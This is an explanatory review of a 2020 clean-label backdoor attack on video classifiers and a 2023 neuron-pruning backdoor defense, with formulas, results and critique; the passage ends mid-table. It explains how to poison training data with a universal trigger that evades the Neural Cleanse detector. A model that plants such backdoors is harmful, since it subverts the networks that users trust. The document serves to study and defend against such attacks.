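# Yu-Gang Jiang's work on backdoor attacks and backdoor defenses in deep networks

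## What a backdoor is and what attacker and defender are assumed to know

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained neural network. The network classifies ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer that an attacker chose. Attackers usually plant the rule by adding altered examples to the training data. This is a risk because many people download trained networks from strangers or train their own on data that nobody has checked.

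Yu-Gang Jiang, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, co-authored two papers on backdoors. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces an attack on networks that recognize human actions in video. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for removing a backdoor from a network.

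Neither paper states who did which part of the work. The 2020 paper appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Its first author is Shihao Zhao of Fudan. Jiang is the last of its six authors and a corresponding author, along with Xingjun Ma, then at the University of Melbourne. The 2023 paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference. Its first author is Yige Li of Xidian University. Jiang is the last of its seven authors, but the corresponding authors are Ma, by then at Fudan and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Xixiang Lyu of Xidian. Only Jiang and Ma worked on both papers.

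### A patch in the corner of a video

The video attack is a simple example. Zhao and colleagues used UCF-101, a standard collection of clips that each show one of 101 human actions. They chose ApplyEyeMakeup as the target class, which is the answer the attacker wants. They put a 20-by-20-pixel square in the bottom right corner of some of the makeup clips in the training data. The square covers about 0.8 percent of each 224-by-224-pixel frame. A network trained on this data still recognizes a clip of someone cycling, but when the attacker adds the square to that clip, the network usually answers "applying eye makeup".

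From the outside, a backdoor attack resembles an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a normally trained network gets it wrong. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compared adversarial examples to bugs in a program that nobody sabotaged, whereas an attacker plants a backdoor in the network deliberately. This gives the attacker some freedom. To fool a normally trained network with a sticker on a stop sign, an attacker has to find a pattern that exploits the network's weaknesses. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the sticker first, perhaps an inconspicuous one, and trains the network to react to it.

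A backdoor can be dependably distinguished from an adversarial change by whether somebody tampered with the network or its training data. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues added another distinction, that an adversarial change works on only one image while a trigger works on any. This is too strict, because researchers had already found universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool an untampered network on many different images. The 2020 attack on video plants a pattern of this kind, a universal adversarial trigger, as a backdoor.

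### Wrong labels and right ones

Gu and colleagues introduced the simplest form of the attack. In their scenario, a user pays an outside company to train a network and accepts it if it does well on held-out images. A dishonest company stamps the trigger on a random share of the training images, changes their labels to the target class and trains on the mixture. A user who tests only on clean images can't detect the backdoor, because the network's accuracy on them barely changes. With handwritten digits and a single bright pixel as the trigger, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network classified at least 99.9 percent of triggered images as the attacker intended. With street signs, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the network classify 90 percent of stop signs as speed limits, while average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0 to 89.3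 percent. When they photographed a stop sign with a real Post-it on it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95 percent confidence.

In the street-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. This observation underlies later attempts, including the 2023 paper's, to eliminate a backdoor by removing the neurons that carry it.

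BadNets can be detected because it mislabels the images it alters, such as a photograph of a dog labeled "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that a simple check can catch this. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole training set by loss, a measure of how badly the classifier's prediction disagrees with the given label. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were plainly mislabeled and all had the same mark.

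A clean-label attack avoids the problem by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels alone. An inspector sees a bird labeled "bird" and moves on. But because the label is correct, the network can learn to recognize the bird and ignore the trigger. In BadNets, the trigger is a mark in the corner, and it is the only thing that the mislabeled dog, truck and frog have in common, so the network has to rely on it. When Turner and colleagues restricted BadNets to correctly labeled images, it mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the trigger redirected more than half of the test images for only one of the ten classes. The original version, with wrong labels, had worked with about 75 poisoned images.

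Their remedy was to make the poisoned images harder to recognize, so that the mark becomes the easier thing to learn. They tried two ways of doing it. One used a generative adversarial network, a model that produces images from points in an abstract space. They found the points that correspond to a target-class image and to an image of another class, moved a short way from one toward the other, and used the picture that the model produced there. The other way, which worked better, borrowed from adversarial examples. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a separately trained classifier with loss $\mathcal{L}$, the attacker looks for

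$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y),$$

that is, the image within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original that the classifier finds hardest to label correctly. The attacker then stamps the trigger on it and keeps the true label. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a person still sees a bird. With 75 such images, 1.5 percent of the target class, the trigger redirected more than half of the test images for half of the classes.

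Turner and colleagues also checked that the attack works for the reason they gave. They tracked the network's loss on the poisoned images during training, with and without the trigger. The loss was at least as low as on clean images when the trigger was present, but stayed high to the end of training when it was absent, so the network had never properly learned the content of those images and was relying on the trigger. When they poisoned every image of the target class, the network could not recognize clean images of that class at all. Random crops and flips of the training images, a routine step in training, made a trigger in one corner nearly useless, so they had to copy it into all four corners.

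### Three numbers, and a trap in one of them

Papers on backdoors report two results for every experiment. Clean accuracy (CA) is the network's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. If $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, then

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \ne y_{\text{target}}\big].$$

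An attacker wants a high attack success rate (ASR) and high clean accuracy (CA). A defender wants a low ASR and an unchanged CA. Neither is worth much alone, since a defense that makes the network useless also reduces the ASR to zero.

Without the condition after the bar, a clean network would have an ASR of about 10 percent on a ten-class problem, simply because it correctly classifies members of the target class. Some definitions omit the condition, including the one in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025). Li and colleagues describe ASR loosely as accuracy on backdoored test data, but they report values as low as 0.20 percent on CIFAR-10 for networks that still classify clean images well. Those values are only possible if they left out the target class.

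The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker alters, but the two papers use different denominators. Li and colleagues, like the survey, divide by the size of the whole training set, so their 10 percent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 of 50,000 images. Zhao and colleagues mostly divide by the size of the target class. Their usual rate of 30 percent means 30 of the 101 makeup clips in UCF-101, or 0.3 percent of its training data. In HMDB-51, which has 51 classes, the same 30 percent is 0.6 percent of the data.

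Counted the 2023 paper's way, the 2020 attack's "30 percent" is less than a thirtieth of that paper's standard 10 percent, although the uncorrected figures make it look three times as large. It is also well below the 1 percent at which Li and colleagues say their own defense begins to struggle. Clean-label attacks also have a maximum poisoning rate that BadNets lacks, because they can use only the target class. On CIFAR-10 that class is a tenth of the data, so the 8 percent that Li and colleagues list for Turner's attack would be 4,000 images, or 80 percent of the class.

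### Neural Cleanse

Both papers use a detector called Neural Cleanse. The 2020 paper uses it to check that its attack escapes detection, and the 2023 paper uses it as a baseline to improve on. Wang and colleagues built it on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a network classify pictures of every other class as "bird" normally takes a large change to the pictures, but if the network has a backdoor to "bird", a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

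The method therefore takes each class $y_t$ in turn and searches for the smallest patch that sends clean images there. The patch consists of a pattern of colors $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how far the pattern covers each pixel:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the patched images are classified as $y_t$, and the term $|m|$, the sum of the mask values, keeps the patch small. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still redirected more than 99 percent of the images. This gives one candidate trigger per class, and they then looked for a class whose trigger is suspiciously small. For each trigger, they divided the distance between its size and the median size by the typical distance (the median absolute deviation times 1.4826).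 The result is called the anomaly index, and a class counts as infected if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

In the tests, all six backdoored networks scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2. In several cases the search also recovered a pattern close to the real trigger. For a white square of 16 pixels on traffic signs, it returned a patch of size 14.7 in the same place. The method also flagged some classes wrongly, mostly in a face recognition network with 1,283 people, where it flagged 23 classes in addition to the backdoor's actual target.

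The procedure depends on the infected class needing a noticeably smaller patch than the other classes. Large triggers remove this difference. On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, a square trigger wider than 14 pixels went undetected. Backdoors also went undetected in a network where the attacker had infected more than 8 of the 43 classes, because a small patch was then no longer unusual. The procedure would probably also have trouble with any trigger whose recovered patch is no smaller than those of uninfected classes, whatever the size of the trigger itself.

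### What each side knows

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker and the defender each know, can change and want. The two papers start at different stages of a network's lifecycle.

| | Zhao and colleagues, attack | Li and colleagues, defense |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A user is about to train a video network on data that includes the attacker's clips | A user has a network with a working backdoor |
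| Attacker's knowledge | The network's architecture and the training data, but no other detail of the training | Varies with the attack, from part of the training data to everything |
| Attacker's reach | A small number of training clips, with their labels left correct | Training data and, in some attacks, the training process or the finished weights |
| Defender's means | Whatever the tested defense requires, such as the training set or the finished network | The network and about 1 percent of clean data |
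| Aim | The target class whenever the trigger is present, normal behavior otherwise | Remove the backdoor at little cost in clean accuracy; identify the trigger and target class |

The 2020 attacker does not control the training and is therefore weaker than the dishonest company in BadNets. Knowing the architecture and having the data is still a considerable advantage. Zhao and colleagues used this advantage to train clean networks with the victim's architecture, then computed their triggers on those networks. Turner and colleagues assumed that their main attacker knew even more, including the training procedure, but they also tested one who had to use a different architecture and a different image collection. That attack was weaker but still often succeeded.

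The important assumption about the 2023 defender is that they have some clean data, which Li and colleagues call defense data. In most of their experiments this is 500 images, or 1 percent of CIFAR-10. They also used 500 images for a 12-class subset of ImageNet, which is about 4 percent of its 12,406 training images. They suggest using training examples that someone has examined carefully. That is reasonable against BadNets, because a careful person will notice a dog labeled "bird", but clean-label attacks are designed to pass such an examination. If an attacker has poisoned 0.3 percent of a training set, 500 images drawn from it at random will contain one or two poisoned ones on average, and looking at them may not reveal which. A defender who fears such an attack would do better to get the 500 images from another source.

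Li and colleagues test their defense against a wider range of attackers than the 2020 paper describes. Some of the twelve attacks in their main experiments only alter training data, as BadNets and Turner's attack do, while others interfere with training or edit the finished network's weights. The twelve do not include the 2020 video attack, and all of the experiments use still images.

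## The universal trigger in the 2020 attack on video models

Zhao and colleagues first tested the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, which adds faint noise to images of the target class and stamps a fixed mark on them, and found that it worked less well on harder data. With 30 percent of the target class poisoned, it succeeded 78.2 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, 43.7 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 1.1 percent on the video dataset UCF-101.

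They blamed four "strict conditions": inputs with more dimensions, such as video; high resolution; a "sparse" dataset, with many classes and few examples of each; and correct labels, which the attacker cannot change. The table below gives their results and the conditions they marked for each. VOC2012-10 contains ten random classes from a photograph collection, and UCF-10 contains ten random classes from UCF-101. ResNet50 is an image network, and I3D is a video network.

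| Data | Network | Sparse | High resolution | Video | Success of Turner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | no | no | no | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | yes | no | no | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 | ResNet50 | no | yes | no | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 | I3D | no | no | yes | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 | I3D | yes | yes | yes | 1.1% |

The conditions are less separate than the table's columns make them look. Labels are correct in every row, so the table can't show how much correct labels weaken the attack. It lists UCF-10 as low resolution, but the paper gives the input size of its video networks as 224 by 224 pixels, which it calls high resolution for photographs. If the UCF-10 clips were also that size, the attack did better on high-resolution video than on high-resolution photographs.

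The effect of resolution is also hard to isolate. The table marks VOC2012-10 as not sparse, but a later part of the paper calls VOC2012 sparse, with around 400 images per class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, so the drop from 78.2 to 25.2 percent may come partly from having fewer images. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) gives some separate support for the resolution condition, as it also reports that earlier clean-label attacks fail on high-resolution datasets.

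UCF-10 and UCF-101 use the same network and the same kind of clip, but going from 10 classes to 101 cut the attack's success rate from 47.2 to 1.1 percent. The attacker poisoned 30 percent of the target class both times, which was about 3 percent of all the training data with 10 classes and 0.3 percent with 101. This smaller share seems to have hurt the attack more than the use of video did. *Look, Listen, and Attack* later revisited the conclusion that image attacks work less well on video.

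### How the attack works

Zhao and colleagues replaced the arbitrary mark with a pattern computed for the target class. The attacker starts by training a clean network on clean data. They fill a small square in the corner of the frame with random colors and paste it onto clips from every class except the target. For each clip, they calculate how the colors in the square should change to make the clean network favor the target class, and they change them slightly in that direction. They then carry the altered square over to other clips and repeat. Apart from a constant factor, the goal is

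$$\min_{t}\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} -\log h_y\big((1-m)\cdot x_i + m\cdot t\big).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the clips from other classes, $t$ is the pattern, and $m$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. The term $h_y$ is the probability the clean network gives the target class $y$. The sum is small only if the same pattern pushes all the clips toward the target class, so the paper calls the pattern a universal adversarial trigger.

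Neural Cleanse, the detector described above, uses nearly the same formula to look for a hidden trigger, but it also searches for the patch's location and penalizes large patches. In effect, the attacker runs the detector's search on a clean network and then uses the resulting pattern as the trigger.

Next, the attacker takes some clips of the target class and adds faint noise, so that the network learns less from their real content. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of noise. "Uniform" noise pushes the clean network toward giving every class the same probability. "Targeted" noise often makes the clean network confidently predict a different class. Despite the name, the formula in the paper only pushes the clip away from its correct label, as Turner's does, without specifying a new one.

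Finally, the attacker stamps the trigger on the noisy clips, keeps their correct labels and releases them with the rest of the data. Once a user has trained a network on this data, the attacker can stamp the same trigger on any other clip without adding noise.

### Results

On UCF-101 with the I3D network, the new attack succeeded 82.2 percent of the time, with 30 poisoned makeup clips and a 20-by-20-pixel trigger.

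Across ten target classes, the attack's success rate ranged from 70.2 percent for horse racing to 91.3 percent for playing the dhol, a drum, while Turner's attack never exceeded 3.8 percent. Zhao and colleagues say that clean accuracy showed no obvious decline, but they give figures only for the clean networks. Their method also beat Turner's attack on photographs from five VOC2012 classes.

Larger triggers worked better. A 16-by-16-pixel patch succeeded 61.2 percent of the time, and a 28-by-28 patch succeeded 93.7 percent of the time. The smaller patch covers 256 of the frame's 50,176 pixels, or about 0.5 percent, not the 0.005 percent stated in the paper.

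To find out which ingredient mattered, Zhao and colleagues tried three triggers, each with and without the noise:

| Trigger | Data | No noise | Targeted noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | UCF-101 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | HMDB-51 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Random pattern, different in each frame | UCF-101 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| | HMDB-51 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Universal trigger | UCF-101 | 61.1% | 82.2% | 76.9% |
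| | HMDB-51 | 69.2% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

The universal trigger accounts for most of the attack's success. Noise raises its success rate by 12 to 21 percentage points but does almost nothing for the other triggers. The random pattern shows that a flickering patch is not enough. The smallest differences probably mean little, since the paper reports no repeated runs. The fixed trigger with targeted noise scores 0.0 percent here and 1.1 percent in the comparison of ten target classes, although the two setups appear identical.

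### Why poisoning every clip fails

The attack's success rate was above 60 percent when the attacker poisoned between 20 and 70 percent of the target class, but it fell to nearly zero when they poisoned all of it. This is strange, because at that point the trigger appears in every makeup clip and in no other clip, which should make it a nearly ideal feature for recognizing the class.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the trigger works because it resembles the target class as a clean network represents it. If few clean makeup clips are left, the new network doesn't learn their usual features and relies on something more conspicuous than the trigger. They don't say what.

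The noise is one possible explanation. When the attacker poisons the whole class, every makeup clip has noise across the entire frame, so the network could learn to recognize the class by the noise and ignore the trigger in the corner. The attack would then fail, because the clips the attacker later wants misclassified have the trigger but no noise. Poisoning the whole class with the trigger alone would test this, but Zhao and colleagues report no such experiment.

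If the paper's explanation is right, the universal trigger depends on features that the network learns from clean clips, unlike the yellow square in BadNets, which had no meaning for the network before training.

### Backdoor or adversarial pattern

The trigger may also fool networks that nobody has poisoned, because the attacker optimized it to fool a clean network. One could test this by training another clean network and showing it clips with the trigger. If it classified, say, 60 percent of them as eye makeup, the backdoor would account only for the attack's success beyond that 60 percent.

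The paper's text gives no such figure. The horizontal axis of its plot of success against poisoning rate starts at zero, but Zhao and colleagues don't discuss the result at that rate. Fudan University's US patent on the attack, *System and Method for Video Backdoor Attack* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), lists Jiang as the first inventor and repeats the paper's results without adding this test.

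Tran, Li and Mądry had already run this test in 2018, in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, on backdoors that used small marks such as a single pixel. In their main experiments, a clean network assigned between 0 and 8 percent of the marked images to the target class, while most of the poisoned networks assigned about 90 percent or more, so almost all of that success came from the poisoning.

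A trigger optimized on a clean network could give a very different result. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) call a trigger "positive" if it already moves a clean network toward the target class, and "neutral" if it has no effect until the network is poisoned. They report that positive triggers have a low success rate without poisoning and a much higher one with it. This finding may not apply to the video attack, because Huang and colleagues compute a new, faint pattern for each image and spread it over the whole image, while the video attack puts the same visible patch on every clip.

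Adding targeted noise to the poisoned training clips raised the video attack's success rate on UCF-101 from 61.1 to 82.2 percent, though the test clips contained no noise in either case. Unless the difference is chance, some of the attack's success comes from what the network learned from the poisoned clips.

Other results suggest that the adversarial part is large. With the same number of poisoned clips, the network learned almost nothing about a fixed or random patch. The experiments also made it easy for a pattern to transfer, since the attacker's clean I3D network and the victim's network both started from weights trained on Kinetics-400, another video collection. Under the paper's threat model, a real attacker would have to guess the starting weights, which may not be hard if the victim uses a popular public set.

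Some video systems combine a network that takes color frames as input with one that takes only optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. Zhao and colleagues put the trigger in the color frames and computed the flow from them. With 70 percent of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 68.5 percent of the time on the color network, 15.2 percent on the flow network and 54.7 percent on the two combined. They explain that a trigger made for color doesn't transfer well to flow. But the flow network had also trained on the poisoned clips and could have learned the motion pattern the patch produces. It mostly didn't, which suggests that poisoning does little when the pattern isn't already suited to the network.

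Zhao and colleagues also report 68.1 percent success after poisoning 0.001 percent of the entire dataset. UCF-101 has 9,537 training clips in its first standard split, according to the dataset catalog of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, so 0.001 percent is about a tenth of one clip. Taken literally, this means the trigger worked about two thirds of the time on a network trained without any poisoned clips. More likely, they wrote a fraction as a percentage, as they seem to have done with the patch size. A fraction of 0.001 would be about ten clips, or a tenth of the target class. Even this is hard to reconcile with their statement that success drops dramatically when less than 20 percent of the class is poisoned.

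### Resistance to defenses

The abstract calls the attack resistant to state-of-the-art defenses. The conclusion adds "to some extent", which is closer to the results.

The simplest defense Zhao and colleagues tried was data augmentation, which randomly crops, rotates or leaves out frames during training. It reduced the attack's success rate from 82.2 to 56.3 percent. They say an attacker can make up for this by poisoning more clips. That may work up to a point, but they had already poisoned 30 percent of the target class, which they call the best rate.

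Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor, as the poisoned I3D network's anomaly index stayed below 2, the level at which the method flags a network. Zhao and colleagues explain that the patches Neural Cleanse recovers for other classes affect the network much as the real trigger does, so the target class doesn't stand out. This is plausible, given how closely the attack imitates the detector's search. However, they don't report whether Neural Cleanse can find an ordinary backdoor in I3D. Its designers tested it on images, and it might perform poorly on video whatever the trigger.

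Spectral signatures, the defense that Tran and colleagues introduced, caught almost all the poisoned clips. It examines the training data instead of the finished network. The user trains a network on the suspect data and takes one class at a time. For each example $x_i$ in the class, they record the network's internal representation $R(x_i)$, a list of numbers from one of its later layers. If a trigger strongly influences the network's decisions, the poisoned examples should form a group of their own. The user finds the direction $v$ along which the representations vary most and gives each example the score

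$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average representation for the class. A high score means that the example lies far from the average in that direction. The user deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Zhao and colleagues applied this method to the 101 makeup clips, 30 of them poisoned. It removed 28 poisoned clips and 2 clean ones. With the trigger but no noise, it removed 29 poisoned clips and 1 clean one. With noise but no trigger, it removed only 12 poisoned clips and 18 clean ones, not much better than choosing 30 clips at random, which would remove about 9 poisoned ones on average. So the universal trigger, which makes the attack work, also makes the poisoned clips easy to find. Huang and colleagues likewise describe the 2020 trigger as easy to detect with spectral signatures.

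The test also favored the attack. Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times as many examples as they think an attacker could have poisoned, to leave a margin for error. For 30 poisoned clips that would be 45 deletions, but Zhao and colleagues deleted only 30. Deleting 45 might have removed the two surviving clips as well.

They reply that a few poisoned clips are enough, since the attack still succeeds more than 40 percent of the time with less than 1 percent of the data poisoned. It's unclear which data they mean. If they mean the whole training set, their standard 30 clips are already less than 1 percent of it, so the figure doesn't show whether two clips would be enough. If they mean the target class, 1 percent would be a single clip. If one poisoned clip is enough for 40 percent success, the trigger probably depends very little on poisoning.

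Poisoning fewer clips might help an attacker get past the filter. Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates poisoned and clean clips if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ bounds the spread within each group. For this guarantee to hold with a smaller share, the averages must be farther apart. Zhao and colleagues ran the filter only with 30 percent of the class poisoned, so their results don't show how well it works at lower shares.

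They also don't report retraining the network after filtering, although retraining is part of the defense. Tran and colleagues found that the defense can work even when the filter misses many poisoned images. In one of their experiments, 57 poisoned images remained after filtering, but the retrained network assigned 2.0 percent of triggered images to the target class, down from 74.2 percent before filtering and close to the 1.2 percent for a clean network.

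Retraining I3D on the 69 clean clips and 2 poisoned ones that the filter left would have been especially informative. If the attack then failed, spectral signatures would be an effective defense against it. If it still succeeded, the trigger would probably be working mostly as an adversarial perturbation, and cleaning the training data wouldn't stop it.

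## Backdoor neurons and the 2023 defense that prunes them

Li and colleagues' defense, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), assumes that some neurons in a backdoored network carry the backdoor while others handle normal classification. If so, a defender who can find the backdoor neurons can delete them and keep the rest.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used the name "backdoor neurons" for neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues had already seen such neurons in their street-sign network, and Liu and colleagues also found them in networks for face and speech recognition.

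Li and colleagues write the network's weights as $\theta = \theta_c \cup \theta_b$, where $\theta_c$ serves the clean task and $\theta_b$ the backdoor. They warn that the two sets can overlap ($\theta_c \cap \theta_b \neq \emptyset$). Jiang also co-authored *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which extends the 2023 paper and repeats the warning. Where the overlap is large, deleting the backdoor also damages normal classification.

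An attacker can create this overlap on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, removed its silent neurons, trained the backdoor into the neurons that remained, and then put the removed neurons back as decoys. A defender who deletes silent neurons removes only the decoys at first. On the face recognition network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23 percent by the time pruning weakened the backdoor.

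### Two earlier ways to find backdoor neurons

In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data drops too far. The defender then fine-tunes the network by training it briefly on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails because clean inputs don't activate the backdoor neurons, so training barely changes them. On the speech network, fine-tuning alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) only from 77 to 44 percent, while pruning and fine-tuning together cut it to 2 percent. The combination also worked against the decoys, because the backdoor was then in neurons that clean inputs do activate, so fine-tuning could change them.

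Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights and biases. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited factor, choosing the factors that most increased the network's error on clean images. Backdoored networks failed under smaller changes than clean ones did, and they mostly classified the images as the target class even though none contained the trigger. Wu and Wang concluded that the most sensitive neurons carry the backdoor.

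To find those neurons, ANP learns a mask $m$ with one value between 0 and 1 for each neuron:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the disturbances, $\epsilon$ is their maximum size, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights by its own mask value. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ on clean data appears twice because the masked network should be accurate both without disturbances and under the worst ones allowed, and $\alpha$ balances these two aims. The defender then deletes the neurons whose mask value is below 0.2. With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, ANP cut the success rate of BadNets from 99.97 to 0.45 percent. Across six attacks, it lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.47 percentage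 points.

### Unlearn, recover, prune

RNP also begins by damaging the network. Using the defense data $\mathcal{D}_d$, the defender runs training in reverse and changes the weights to increase the error:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_d}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y)\big].$$

They stop when accuracy falls to about the level of random guessing, which is 10 percent on CIFAR-10. Attackers design backdoors to leave normal behavior unchanged, so the backdoor should remain when normal behavior is gone.

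The backdoor survived unlearning in one run against BadNets. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 93 to 34 percent, while the attack success rate stayed at 100 percent. Li and colleagues posted the log of this run with their *Code for ICML 2023 Paper "Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense"* (2023). The run stopped once accuracy on the 500 defense images dropped below 20 percent, so the network had not quite reached chance.

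Next, the defender freezes the damaged weights, $\hat\theta$, and gives each filter a mask value that starts at 1. A filter is a group of weights that together produce one feature map, and when these papers count pruned "neurons" in a convolutional network, they are counting filters. The defender now adjusts only the mask, to bring the error on the same images back down:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_d}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),y)\big].$$

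Finally, the defender goes back to the original network and deletes the filters whose mask value is below a threshold. The remaining weights do not change.

According to the log, the recovered network's clean accuracy was only 84 percent after 20 passes over the defense data, and the trigger still worked 70 percent of the time. The defender therefore uses the mask from that network instead of keeping the network itself. When Li and colleagues used the mask to delete 24 filters from the original network, the attack success rate fell to 6.6 percent and clean accuracy was 92.8 percent.

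### Why recovery is said to expose the backdoor

Unlearning can change each weight separately, but recovery can only scale down whole filters. ResNet-18, the network in most of these experiments, has about 11 million weights and, by Wu and Wang's count, 4,810 neurons. Li and colleagues consider this asymmetry essential. If recovery could also change each weight, it could undo the unlearning, and the defender would learn nothing about the backdoor from the result.

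According to *Expose Before You Defend*, the backdoor filters get low values because backdoor neurons contribute little to normal classification, so recovery can repurpose them and changes them more than the others. The damaged network's behavior also suggests a simpler reason. It assigns nearly every image to the target class, so turning down the filters that favor that class quickly restores accuracy.

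Later measurements complicate the idea that unlearning leaves the backdoor neurons alone. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, unlearned backdoored networks in two ways, once on clean images and once on images with the trigger. For each neuron $k$, they added up how far its weights had moved from their original values:

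$$\text{NWC}_k=\sum_i\big|\theta^{\text{unlearned}}_{k,i}-\theta^{\text{original}}_{k,i}\big|.$$

The neurons that changed most when the network unlearned clean images also tended to change most when it unlearned the trigger. One would expect the opposite if separate groups of neurons handled clean images and the trigger.

Lin and colleagues found that unlearning on clean images made neurons respond more strongly to triggered images, while their response to clean images hardly changed. They suggest the backdoor survives because unlearning amplifies its response, which drowns out the clean one. They also think the neurons that change most may contribute to clean accuracy, which is the overlap Li and colleagues warned about. Their illustrations come from the last convolutional layer of one type of network, so other layers may behave differently. RNP could still work if Lin and colleagues are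 right, because it only needs the backdoor filters to end up with the lowest mask values.

Li and colleagues tested whether both steps are necessary by leaving out one at a time. Against BadNets, clean accuracy was only 40.5 percent without recovery, and the attack success rate stayed at 100 percent without unlearning.

Their 2024 results suggest that unlearning is helpful but less essential. When they learned the mask and pruned without damaging the network first, the ASR of BadNets was 30.7 percent, and the average over ten attacks was 7.5 percent. With unlearning, the figures were 0.4 and 1.4 percent. Disturbing the weights, much as ANP does, can also expose a backdoor. It scored 0.88 on a measure of how well a method removes accuracy while keeping the backdoor, compared with 0.92 for unlearning.

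### Twelve attacks on CIFAR-10

In the main test, Li and colleagues gave RNP 500 clean images and ran it against twelve attacks. RNP reduced the average attack success rate from 96.34 to 5.03 percent, while ANP reduced it to 14.25 percent. RNP also lowered average clean accuracy from 93.54 to 92.18 percent.

RNP beat ANP on nine of the twelve attacks. One of its losses was on Dynamic, which generates a different trigger for each image. Its largest win was on FC ("feature collision"), a clean-label attack that makes a poisoned image resemble an image of another class in the network's internal representation. RNP cut the ASR of FC to 1.80 percent, while ANP left it at 74.75 percent.

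The FC attack alone accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the averages. Without it, the average would be about 8.8 percent for ANP and 5.3 percent for RNP. RNP would still be ahead, but a defender who isn't worried about FC would have much less reason to prefer it. Li and colleagues say that RNP also consistently outperforms ANP on GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset, but their figures don't fully support this.

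Comparisons like these also depend on how each team sets up the competing method. Wu and Wang reported that ANP left BadNets with an ASR of 0.45 percent, averaged over five runs. In *Expose Before You Defend*, ANP leaves it at 14.96 percent, also on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. Results can also vary between runs of the same method. When Wu and Wang repeated ANP against Turner's attack, the ASR averaged 3.98 percent with a standard deviation of 2.83 points. A difference of a point or two between methods on a single attack therefore means little.

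### How many filters to delete

RNP ranks filters, and the defender has to decide how many to prune. In Li and colleagues' experiments with BadNets, deleting 23 filters left the attack success rate (ASR) at 81 percent. Deleting 41, less than 1 percent of the network's filters, reduced it to 0.2 percent. Deleting 178 reduced clean accuracy to 86.92 percent. The range between too few and too many was wide, but a defender without the trigger can't measure the ASR and so can't tell when the backdoor is gone.

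A fixed threshold doesn't entirely solve this. The paper uses a mask value of 0.7, but in the posted log most of the change happened between 0.1 and 0.3:

| Mask threshold | Filters deleted | ASR | Clean accuracy |
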